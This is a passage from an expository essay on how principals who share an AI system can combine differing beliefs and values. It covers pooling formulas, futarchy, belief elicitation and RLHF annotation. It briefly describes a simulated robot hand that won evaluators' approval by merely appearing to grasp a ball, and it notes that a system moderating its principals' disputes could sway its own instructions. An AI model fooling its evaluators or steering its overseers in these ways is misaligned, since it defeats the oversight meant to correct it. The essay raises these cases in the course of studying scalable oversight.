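This rule limits which probabilities the group may use, but lets it discard almost all of them. Kurata and Nakamura also limit what it may discard. Two politicians are considering a reform that is worth 30 to both of them in a good state and −70 in a bad one. The status quo is worth 0, so the reform is worthwhile only if the good state is at least 70% likely. One politician considers 60% to 80% plausible and the other 20% to 30%, so neither clearly favours the reform. Under the common-taste rule alone,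 the group could adopt 80% as its only probability and approve the reform.

Kurata and Nakamura require that, where tastes do not conflict, if no member considers one act at least as good as another, the group must not either. They prove that, whichever distribution one picks from each member's set, the group's set must then include at least one weighted average of those picks. In the example, the group's set must include a probability between 30% and 60%, and the reform no longer clearly wins.

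Oddly, this means a group can be less decisive when its members' beliefs are closer together. The two politicians' ranges do not overlap, so the group can use a single probability, such as 45%, and rank every option. The original French and British ranges overlap between 40% and 50%, and the group must keep every probability in that overlap, so it will leave some options unranked.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, consider people who accept the same odds but are unsure of their own values, so each has a set of utility functions. Here the group can respect all its members' hesitations without a dictator. It respects them exactly when, for every choice of one utility function from each member's set, the group's own set contains a weighted sum of the chosen functions. The proof assumes two outcomes that every utility function ranks in the same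 order. By contrast, respecting every hesitation about probabilities led to dictatorship over utilities.

### Choosing between the rules

The table shows how each rule applies to the two examples. Where a rule does not apply directly, the table shows what follows from the theorem. The results assume that weights are positive and that a dollar counts equally for Ann and Bill. If both disliked risk to the same degree, the ties would become rejections.

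| Rule | Oil-price bet | Start-up | Needs the parties' beliefs? | Gives a complete ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante Pareto | Accept | Accept | No | No |
| Restricted Pareto | Tie | Accept | Yes | Yes |
| Almost-objective Pareto | Tie | Depends on the group's own probability | No | Yes, once the group has a probability |
| No-betting Pareto | No verdict | Accept | No | No |
| Qu's belief-consistent rule | No verdict | Accept | Yes | No |
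| Unanimity Pareto | No verdict | Accept | Yes | No |
| Belief-neutral criterion | Tie | Accept | Yes | No |
| Common-taste Pareto | Tie | Accept | Yes | Only if the group uses a single probability |

When a rule depends on the parties' beliefs, a party can gain by misreporting its estimates. Under no-betting Pareto, the parties need only show that a suitable belief exists. This helps principals who do not trust one another, although they could still misreport their utilities.

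An incomplete ranking is less of a problem for private trades, since people can keep what they have if a trade is not approved. Gilboa and colleagues contrast such trades with a country's decision about nuclear power or war, which somebody has to make for everyone. Principals who share an AI system must likewise choose one policy for everyone, so if they adopt a rule that only screens out bets, they also need a way to choose among the remaining policies.

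No-betting Pareto allows a deal to be justified by a belief outside the range of the parties' own. The case for allowing this is weaker than it looks, because the possibility that all the parties are wrong calls for caution, and the rule uses it only to approve more deals. It accepts a deal that some outside belief supports, even if other outside beliefs count against it. Gilboa and colleagues defend this as the smallest possible change to the ordinary Pareto principle. That defence may be enough for private trades, but when a policy puts other people at risk, requiring the justifying belief to be a mixture of the parties' own gives better protection against far-fetched justifications.

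*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* sets out three consistency conditions, and any rule that blocks some bets must violate at least one of them. No-betting Pareto can violate the condition that unrelated trades acceptable separately are also acceptable together. Suppose two people invest in an oil well that is worthwhile only if a high oil price is more than 50% likely, while two others invest in an airline that is worthwhile only if a high oil price is less than 50% likely. Each investment passes on its own, but the two fail together because no single belief about the oil price justifies both. An AI policy covers many such choices at once, so principals who apply the test to the whole policy may reject a policy whose parts would each have passed.

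## Aggregating beliefs and values separately

Rules that only screen out bets do not give a complete ranking of policies. Principals who need one can first settle on a single probability for each state and a single utility for each outcome, then rank the policies by expected utility. Harsanyi's weighted sum is the usual way to combine the utilities. There are two rival formulas for combining the probabilities, and they can lead to opposite decisions.

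### Linear and geometric pooling

*Pooling* means combining several parties' probabilities into one. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average, as in Gilboa and colleagues' 2004 theorem. *Geometric pooling* raises each party's probability for a state *s* to the power of that party's weight and multiplies the results:

P(s) = k × P₁(s)^v₁ × P₂(s)^v₂ × …

The weights add up to 1 in both formulas, and the constant *k* rescales the products so that the probabilities of all the states add up to 1.

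Suppose two parties with equal weights give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Both formulas give 0.5. The parties then see evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, which multiplies each party's odds by four. The first party's odds go from 9:1 to 36:1, a probability of 0.973, and the second's go from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 0.308.

If the group averages and then updates, it moves from even odds to 4:1, a probability of 0.8. If it updates and then averages, it gets about 0.64. Geometric pooling gives 0.8 in either order, because the group's odds are the square root of the product of the parties' odds, and √(36 × 4/9) = 4.

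The 0.64 is lower because averaging the updated beliefs equally ignores how well each party predicted the evidence. Suppose the evidence had a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis was true and 0.2 if it was false. The first party then gave the evidence a probability of 0.74, and the second gave it 0.26. Weighting their updated beliefs by these probabilities gives 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308, which is 0.8 again.

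*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* argues that a group may be right to use this information. In its example, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, so averaging their new beliefs gives mild and severe 50% each. Averaging their original beliefs and then updating gives mild only 9%, since Alice had thought any outbreak unlikely. Geometric pooling gives no answer here, because there is no state that both consider possible.

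The same paper proves that if pooling before updating must always give the same result as updating before pooling, a group that also respects its experts' unanimous advice has to copy one expert. The proof assumes that the group becomes no less optimistic about an act when all the experts become more optimistic about it. If the two orders need to give the same result only when the experts had agreed on how likely the evidence was, the group can use linear pooling.

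### Dietrich's theorem

In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) argues for geometric pooling on the ground that a rational group should keep to its own plans. He illustrates this with a new version of the duel. The first man still values winning at 1 and dying at −5, but the second values winning at 1 and dying at 0. The second man will win if he is stronger or has a better weapon.

| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
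|---|---|---|---|
| First man's belief | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second man's belief | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Linear pool | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Geometric pool | 50.4% | 12.2% | 37.4% |

Averaging the men's utilities gives 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. Both men want to fight, but a duel is worth about −0.75 to the group under either formula, so the group prefers no duel.

The men then learn that neither has a better weapon. Updating the original linear pool on this news raises the first man's chance of winning to 50/60, or 83%, and makes the duel worth about 0.08. But averaging the men's updated beliefs gives him only a 72% chance, which makes the duel worth −0.19, so the group refuses a duel it had planned to fight if it got this news. With geometric pooling, his chance is about 80% whether the group pools beliefs before or after the news, and the duel is worth 0.01, so the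 group fights as planned. A group that abandons its plans in this way can lose money through a series of bets, and people can manipulate it by delaying information.

Dietrich's theorem assumes that there are finitely many outcomes and states, that acts can yield lotteries, and that the members and the group all maximise expected utility. The members' utilities are fixed. Their beliefs can vary freely as long as there is some state that everyone considers possible. The number of states can be anything except two. A rule for deriving the group's preferences from the members' must then satisfy three conditions:

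- *Dynamic rationality*: when everyone learns that an event has occurred, the group's new preferences are its old ones conditional on that event.
- *Minimal Pareto*: if all members have the same probabilities for everything and are all indifferent between two acts, so is the group.
- *Continuity*: gradual changes in the members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump.

A rule satisfies all three if and only if it combines utilities in a weighted sum and beliefs by geometric pooling. The weights on utilities can be zero or negative unless one strengthens the Pareto condition.

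When the members share the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Learning changes beliefs but not utilities, so dynamic rationality requires the group to use the same weighted sum when beliefs differ.

To see why the group's beliefs are geometric, suppose everyone learned that the true state was either *s* or *t*. Only the members' odds of *s* against *t* would then matter. By dynamic rationality, the group's odds of *s* against *t* must depend only on those odds even before anyone learns anything. The odds of *r* against *t* also equal the odds of *r* against *s* times the odds of *s* against *t*. The group's formula must preserve these products, and the only continuous formulas that do so multiply powers of the members' odds. The powers must add up to 1, or the group would change a belief that all its members share.

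This argument needs at least three states, so the theorem excludes the two-state case. The theorem still applies to the parties with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, because each state must specify both whether the hypothesis is true and whether the evidence appears, which gives four states.

The argument applies to groups that keep asking their members what they believe. Principals who write a policy in advance can pool their beliefs once and have the system update the pooled beliefs by Bayes' rule. The system will then act consistently whichever pooling formula they used.

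### How geometric pooling can hide a shared risk

Minimal Pareto protects very little, because it applies only when members agree on every probability. Suppose two principals both have B's utilities from the deployment vote, so they want to deploy only if the probability of failure is below 4.8%. Both put it at 10%, but one assigns 9.5% to misuse and 0.5% to malfunction, while the other does the reverse.

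Linear pooling gives each kind of failure 5%, or 10% in total. Geometric pooling gives each about 2.3%, or 4.6% in total. With geometric pooling, the group therefore deploys, although its members have the same values, agree on the overall risk and both oppose deployment. If they had listed failure as a single state, geometric pooling would have kept it at 10%.

Dietrich would not regard the shared 10% as binding, because it rests on conflicting beliefs. He gives the example of people who all expect Brexit to harm the British economy, some because they think government advisers said so and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. He calls such agreement *indirectly spurious*. This is a reason for the group to look into the 10%, but not to choose a lower figure than either principal believes, because disagreement about how a system might fail gives little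 reason to think it safer.

Linear pooling avoids this problem. According to *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), it is the only method that always produces consistent probabilities from consistent ones, preserves unanimous beliefs, and bases the group's probability for an event only on the members' probabilities for that event. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no formula can both preserve sums, as linear pooling does, and make the order of pooling and updating irrelevant. The exception is to adopt one party's probabilities, which is not a compromise. Some statisticians reply that a pooled probability is nobody's belief and need not behave like one. That may be acceptable for a published forecast, but a group that acts on the pooled probability needs consistent plans.

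A further problem arises when only one party sees the evidence. If that is the party at 0.9, the parties' odds become 36:1 and 1:9, and geometric pooling gives 2:1, or 0.67, instead of 0.8. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) discusses Dietrich and Christian List's condition that one party's evidence must have its full effect. The condition leads to *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies the parties' probabilities without weights. This method gives 0.8 here, but if both parties see the same evidence, it counts that evidence twice and gives 0.94.

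Geometric pooling also gives 0.8 if the parties report their beliefs about the evidence as well as the hypothesis. The informed party then gives zero probability to every state in which the evidence is absent, and a single zero rules out a state for the whole group. But a zero that comes from overconfidence has the same effect.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) proposes that different institutions aggregate values and beliefs. Voters would say what they want, elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare, and speculators would predict which policies would raise it. He calls this system *futarchy*.

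For each proposal, speculators trade an asset that pays more the higher welfare turns out to be. They trade it in two markets, one where trades stand only if the government adopts the proposal and one where they stand only if it does not. The government adopts the proposal if the price is higher in the first market, and traders in the market whose condition is not met get their money back. These prices replace a pooling formula. Traders' influence depends on how much they bet rather than on assigned weights, and those who bet badly have less money to bet with.

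The main technical objection is that the prices may not measure what a policy would cause. The blogger Dynomight proposed a test with two coins, which Bolton Bailey then ran as a real market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser reveals which kind coin B is a day before trading ends, and then flips whichever coin has the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay $1 for heads, and the organiser refunds all trades on the other.

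Coin A is the better choice given what traders know at the start, but they bid the price of coin B well above that of coin A. They could ignore the possibility that B would turn out to be the tails coin, because its price would then fall and they would get their money back. Similarly, a market on releasing an AI system could price release highly because traders expect the release to go ahead only if somebody finds good evidence that the system is safe.

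Hanson accepts the result but calls it a minor flaw. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that the bias arises only when new information comes out after the prices form and before the decision. Organisers can avoid this by deciding as soon as they read the prices and including "wait" among the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on the same blog, he also suggests rejecting about 5% of otherwise successful proposals at random. This would give sound estimates of what happens without a proposal, but estimates of what happens with it could still be biased. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* maintains that putting markets in charge of the decision does not make their prices reflect causal effects.

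Traders may also want to influence the decision itself. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that, in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome can profit by bringing about a worse decision. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, managers who suspected manipulation trusted the market less and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* concludes that systems that judge proposals by the price of an organisation's own token need reviewers to block abusive proposals. Those reviewers then become a central authority.

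In 2025 the blockchain project Optimism compared futarchy with its existing grants council. Each method chose five of the same 22 projects for a grant. Optimism's governance process had set the aim, which was to increase the value of the assets that users deposit on its networks. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters took part with play money, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

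The market and the council agreed on two projects. Over 84 days, deposits at the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits at the council's, mainly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market picked the two best performers, but also the worst project that either side chose. Its forecasts were too high by about $200 million in total. A voter on the council's side objected that they had received little more than a list of names, though the organisers replied that the council had been free to run its usual process.

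Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* suggests that the projects' earlier growth, not the grants, explains most of their later gains. The trial is therefore weak evidence that futarchy can find good policies, because picking projects that are already growing is easier than predicting what a grant will change.

Optimism suggested that play money had encouraged inflated forecasts because traders had nothing to lose. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) rejects the general claim that such markets need real money, citing an experiment its author ran more than 20 years ago. But forecasters in the Optimism trial also had another reason to inflate their predictions, since a high price could win a grant for a project they liked.

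Trials like this test only the betting half of Hanson's proposal. Alea Research makes the same point about MetaDAO, a futarchy platform on which organisations adopt proposals that traders expect to raise their token's price. The price stands in for everyone's values and is much easier to agree on than a measure of welfare. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a few people may decide which values a futarchy serves, even if a routine vote approves their choice.

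### Expert panels and moderated disagreement

In a more familiar arrangement, an expert body assesses the facts and an elected body sets the goals. The US Congressional Budget Office forecasts the economy and the budget, and Congress decides what to do. R Street Institute's *Can prediction markets improve economic news?* (October 2026) notes that the office updates its ten-year outlook only about twice a year, and describes a rival forecast built from prediction markets. For an AI system, an expert panel could supply the world model and a legislature could supply the safety specification, if facts and values can be separated cleanly enough.

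Under this arrangement, the panel still has to pool its members' estimates. If the experts' estimates of the risk of failure range from 2% to 10% and they publish one figure, they have to choose a formula and weights for combining them. If they publish the whole range, the legislature has to choose a figure, and may choose the one that suits its goals.

Other approaches try to reduce the disagreement or work around it. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) set out 29 research directions for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. The directions for systems shared by several people include moderating disagreements in belief and, separately, resolving disagreements about plans.

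Moderating stakeholders' disputes could bring their beliefs closer before anyone pools them, for instance by helping people find the questions on which they differ. But structured debates on AI risk give little reason to expect moderation to resolve every disagreement. A system that moderated disputes among its own principals could also influence the instructions it later received.

People can sometimes agree on a plan while disagreeing about the facts. In the deployment vote, if containment reduced the harm from −100 to −40, deployment would be worth 4.1 to A and 0.5 to B, so both would vote for it without settling whether the risk of failure was 2% or 10%.

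### Who sets the weights, and who would sign

If no such plan is available, A and B may have to pool their probabilities. With equal weights, linear pooling gives a 6% probability of failure and a deployment value of −1.3, while geometric pooling gives about 4.5% and 0.2. The group deploys if B has less than about 35% of the weight under linear pooling, or less than about 53% under geometric pooling.

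Once the parties know what is at stake, bargaining over the formula and the weights is the same as bargaining over the decision. They could set the weights before they know which decisions will arise, or let an outside body set them. It would be better to base the weights on forecasting records, but neither experts nor superforecasters yet have the better record on catastrophic risks.

The parties could also misreport their beliefs. If A claimed that the risk of failure was one in a million, linear pooling would still put it at 5%, and the group would refuse to deploy. Geometric pooling would put it at about 0.03%. Principals who do not trust each other have good reason to avoid geometric pooling, because it gives extreme estimates so much weight.

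Even when the parties report honestly and agree on the weights, they may all prefer the same alternative to the pooled policy. In the earlier example, two people each expect 0.8 from act *a*, for opposite reasons, and 0.6 from the safe act. Pooling their beliefs and utilities with equal weights selects the safe act. If each expects only 0.3 without an agreement, both will agree to pool. But both will then want to abandon the agreement and choose *a*, so somebody else has to enforce it.

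A regulator might reasonably do so if the policy puts other people at risk. If only the two parties bear the consequences, it is unclear who would enforce the agreement or why. The difficulty would disappear if both parties came to believe the pooled probability of 0.5, because each would then value *a* at 0.5 and prefer the safe act. If they kept their own beliefs, they would be agreeing to one policy while both preferred another that was available to them.

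## Whether factual and evaluative disagreement can be told apart

A group that pools beliefs with one formula and utilities with another needs to know each party's beliefs and utilities separately. But it can usually observe only votes, bids or ratings, each of which depends on both.

### Different beliefs behind the same choices

Suppose a principal thinks a system has a 1/3 chance of failing. For any act, let F be the utility of its outcome if the system fails, and W the utility of its outcome if the system works. The act's expected utility is

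F/3 + 2W/3

A second principal cares twice as much about everything that happens if the system fails, but gives failure only a 1/5 chance. To this principal, the same act is worth

(1/5) × 2F + (4/5) × W = 1.2 × (F/3 + 2W/3)

Multiplying every expected utility by 1.2 doesn't change how the acts rank, so the two principals will make the same choices whatever acts are available. Nobody could tell from those choices that one principal thinks failure is more likely and the other considers it worse.

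The same adjustment works for other probabilities. In the deployment vote, B put the risk of failure at 10%. Someone who put it at 2%, but weighed every outcome in the failure state about 5.4 times as heavily as B does, would make the same choices as B.

Savage's theorem derives a unique probability distribution from a person's preferences only if we assume that utilities are *state-independent*, meaning that an outcome is worth the same whichever state occurs. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. If she values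 it six times as much in that case, the same indifference implies a 60% chance.

According to Tsakas, Savage admitted in a letter to Aumann that this difficulty was serious, but chose to put up with it while nobody had a better solution.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a broader result about AI systems that infer what people want from their behaviour. It models behaviour using a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases and false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a chess player who loses may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at losing.

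Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not help, because some very simple explanations fit any behaviour. For example, the person might want nothing and just act that way, or want only to perform the exact actions they perform. A realistic account of human biases takes longer to describe than either of these. An AI system therefore needs assumptions about how people reason that it cannot get from observation. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

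### Asking for beliefs directly

These results apply only to evidence from choices, so the best response is to collect other kinds of evidence. In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane considered letting people compare prizes across states, which would reveal how much more a dollar is worth in one state than in another. Tsakas finds such methods cumbersome because they depend on hypothetical choices.

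A simpler method is to ask for a probability and reward accuracy with a *scoring rule*. Under the quadratic rule, a person who reports probability *r* loses (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 60% expects to lose 0.24 by reporting 60% and 0.33 by reporting 90%. Whatever a person believes, reporting it honestly minimizes their expected loss, provided that a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not the event happens.

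The woman in Tsakas's example does not meet this condition. If she believes her husband has a 60% chance of recovering but values money six times as much if he does, she does best by reporting 90%, the same misleading figure that her insurance choice suggests. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) shows that an expert's stakes in an event can affect the probabilities obtained from lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. Principals who share an AI system usually have large stakes in whether it fails.

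Tsakas solves the problem by asking about something else. Suppose the husband enters a trial that gives half its patients a new drug and the other half a placebo, and his wife does not know which he gets. Researchers offer her bets on whether he got the drug that count only if he recovers. Her stake in his recovery no longer distorts the bets, because he has recovered whenever they pay out. Say that they show a belief of 60%, and that similar bets that count only if he stays paralysed show 20%. She knows that the overall chance of getting the drug is 50%, so her probability of recovery, *x*, must satisfy

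0.6x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.5

which gives 75%. This figure includes the possible benefit of the drug. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery on the placebo is 0.4 × 0.75 / 0.5, or 60%, which is what she believed before the trial.

The method works only if she cares about the drug solely because of its effect on his health and thinks it has some effect. Principals could use a randomly assigned safety patch in the same way if they cared about the patch only because it might prevent a failure.

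Attitudes to risk cause a separate difficulty, because a scoring rule that makes honesty best for someone who is indifferent to risk may not do so for someone who dislikes it (*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026). Economists often deal with this by paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize. That works in theory, but Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, found that when they explained the incentives clearly, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. People told the truth most often when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives. Withholding them may work in surveys, but principals who are bargaining over a policy will work out their own incentives.

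### Value judgements inside factual claims

Even an honest probability may depend on value judgements. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make such judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*.

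One reply is that scientists should report only probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that settling on a probability also means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Such advisers must put their results into a form others can use. If an adviser has to call a borderline risk either "low" or "high", for example, it matters which mistake would be worse.

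Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, argues that value judgements enter much earlier, while scientists are still producing the data. In one of her examples, researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined their livers for cancer. Three groups of experts evaluated the same liver slides over 14 years and got different results, because they used different standards for what counted as a cancerous lesion. A strict standard can miss real cancers, and a loose one can make dioxin look more dangerous than it is.

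Safety testers face the same choice. Suppose an AI system clearly fails in 20 out of 1,000 test runs and does something questionable in another 80. A tester who worries most about false alarms reports a 2% failure rate, and one who worries most about missed failures reports 10%. Like A and B, the two could appear to disagree about the facts, although they saw the same runs and agree about what happened in each.

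Publishing both counts can remove much of the confusion. Everyone can then accept that there were 20 clear failures and 80 doubtful cases, and argue openly about how much the doubtful cases matter. But this does not remove every value judgement. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that critics have refuted some versions of the inductive-risk argument, but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. A laboratory with a limited budget must still decide which dangers to test for, and its published counts will cover only those dangers.

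Some words also combine facts and values. The philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed *thick concepts* such as cruelty. Calling a teacher cruel both describes and criticises how the teacher behaves. Putnam denied that we can split such a word into a neutral description and a separate judgement, because we need to understand what is bad about cruelty to recognise new cases of it.

The words "harm" and "distress" cause similar trouble in AI specifications. In the privacy dispute that Critch described to Filan, one person might count a racing mind and a little sweating as distress, while the other might not.

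Suppose one principal expects 30% of users to be distressed and the other expects 5%. They could agree to count only users who seek medical help for anxiety, and might then both predict 3%. The first could still object that this measure leaves out most of the distress that matters. That objection is about values, so it belongs in the safety specification, while the 3% prediction belongs in the world model. Principals only need a measure they can all accept for one decision, even if Putnam is right that "distress" has no neutral equivalent.

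### Values that influence beliefs

Expected utility theory treats a person's beliefs and utilities as independent. Psychologists who study *motivated reasoning* find that people often judge evidence by whether they like its implications.

In a 2013 experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, 1,111 Americans interpreted a table of results. Some saw a table in which 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 non-users got better and 21 got worse. More users than non-users improved, but users improved at a lower rate (75% against 84%). Other participants saw the same kind of table with labels about gun control and crime, and they were more likely to interpret the numbers correctly if the right answer suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points among people weak at mathematics and 45 points among those strong at it.

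It is doubtful that numerical ability is linked to politically motivated reasoning. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between the two in a large representative sample of Americans. There is more support for the existence of politically motivated reasoning in general. A 2019 meta-analysis by Peter Ditto and colleagues covered 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants, and found that people on the left and right both judged otherwise identical information more favourably when it supported their politics.

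Even this pattern does not prove that values distort beliefs. Someone who already has good evidence that gun control works may reasonably suspect a mistake in a table that suggests otherwise. People with different politics tend to start with different beliefs, and either their values or those beliefs could explain the results, so these experiments also have an identification problem.

People may also say things they do not believe to support their side. John Bullock and colleagues tested this in 2015 by paying Americans for correct answers to factual questions about politics. Small payments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. Rewarding accuracy can therefore help to separate beliefs from values, though people can also sincerely believe what suits them.

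A belief that somebody holds for bad reasons is still a belief, and others can check it against what happens. But a group that pools beliefs and utilities risks counting the same values twice. A principal who is especially afraid of failure may give it both a more negative utility and a higher probability, and so have more influence than the agreed weights allow.

Wishful thinking also makes spurious unanimity more likely. In Mongin's example, both groups supported the bridge because each expected it to bring what they wanted. Such agreements will be more common if people tend to expect what they want than if their beliefs and values are unrelated.

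### Predictions that look like values in AI training data

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a reward model that scores responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The standard formula for the probability that an annotator prefers response *y* to response *z* is

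P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z))

where *r* is the reward and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Nothing in this formula represents what the annotator expects to happen if somebody follows the advice.

The standard method gives all annotators the same reward function and treats their disagreements as noise. Most newer methods give them different reward functions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) divides people into types, each with its own reward function, and aims to maximise the average. Two surveys describe the field similarly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026) gives each annotator an implicit reward function, and *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao et al., 2026) describes differences between annotators as conflicting values.

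Learning a separate reward function for each annotator can turn a factual disagreement into a disagreement about values. Suppose a medical chatbot can recommend a treatment or advise waiting. Two annotators both value a successful treatment at 10, a failed one at −10 and waiting at 0. The first thinks the treatment has an 80% chance of success, so the recommendation is worth 6. The second thinks the chance is 20%, so it is worth −6. Their separate reward functions will record opposite values, which average to zero. But if clinical trials show that the treatment works only 10% of the time, both annotators would value the recommendation at −8, and the average of their original ratings doesn't reflect this.

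Real data can be misread in the same way. Shirali and colleagues use a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle, and estimate separate reward functions for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The groups may well differ in their values, but they may also have different expectations about running costs or charging.

A few methods model beliefs. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. The person prefers a move to the left because they wrongly think a robot that leaves the grid on the left will reappear on the right. An AI system that assumes the person knows the left side is a dead end will infer that they value being on the left.

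Marklund and Van Roy avoid this mistake by giving each sequence of moves the score

r(first step) + r(second step) + … + V(final state)

where V is the person's own estimate of the rewards still to come. The false belief about the grid affects V but not *r*. They prove that if people's choices fit this model, any reward function that explains those choices also ranks complete futures as the person would. The result does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the model makes the kind of assumption about human reasoning that they say is necessary.

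People can also be wrong about what an AI system has already done. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it appeared to be holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the approval as a response to what the evaluator believed had happened, so that the system learns that people want it to grasp the ball.

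Telling factual and evaluative disagreement apart requires a model of what evaluators believe when they see each video, and enough variety in those beliefs. If evaluators believe the ball is lifted exactly when they believe it is grasped, we cannot tell from their ratings which of the two they value. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when evaluators' beliefs vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Their work is theoretical, and they suggest using large AI models to represent evaluators' beliefs in practice.

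Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether beliefs affect ratings. They randomly assigned people to watch a video of a self-driving car driving well, a video of it crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously. Each group had 46 people after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks and balanced the groups.

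Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers participants gave with extreme confidence. Still, random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups started with different values, so the difference probably came from what they believed about the car. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators representative examples of what a system can do before asking for ratings.

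All three methods model a single evaluator who may have false beliefs, and none includes a way to combine ratings from several annotators who differ in both beliefs and values. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, suggests splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each according to the annotators' role. On some questions annotators provide evidence, and on others they have authority as representatives of the public. The chatbot's developer could then ask annotators how likely the treatment is to work and let clinical trial results override their answers. Separately, the developer could ask how much side effects matter and average those answers.

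Asking annotators separate questions about facts and values will help only if they have definite views to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many ratings express no real preference, and that developers should check for this before aggregating them.

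## Why Pareto-optimal policies shift weight to the more accurate party

Principals can look for a Pareto-optimal policy without pooling their beliefs, with each judging policies by their own expected utility. They do not need to separate their beliefs from their values, because Pareto optimality depends only on how each principal ranks the policies. Unexpectedly, as the system acts, such a policy has to give more weight to the utilities of whichever principal better predicted the system's observations.

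*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) first proved that Pareto-optimal policies shift weight to the more accurate party. Critch and Russell gave a second version of the result, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) added an experiment. Critch wanted to make joint ownership of a powerful AI system attractive enough that companies or states would choose it over racing to build separate ones.

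### A bet on the colour of a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give either of them the whole cake or cut it in half. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. The robot will see the cake before dividing it.

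If the robot always cuts the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives a red cake to Alice and a green cake to Bob. Alice then expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

and so does Bob, so both prefer this policy. The colour now matters to the robot's decision only because Alice and Bob disagree about it. Critch and Russell compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer may not affect any other decision the two people make, but it matters to whoever holds the stakes.

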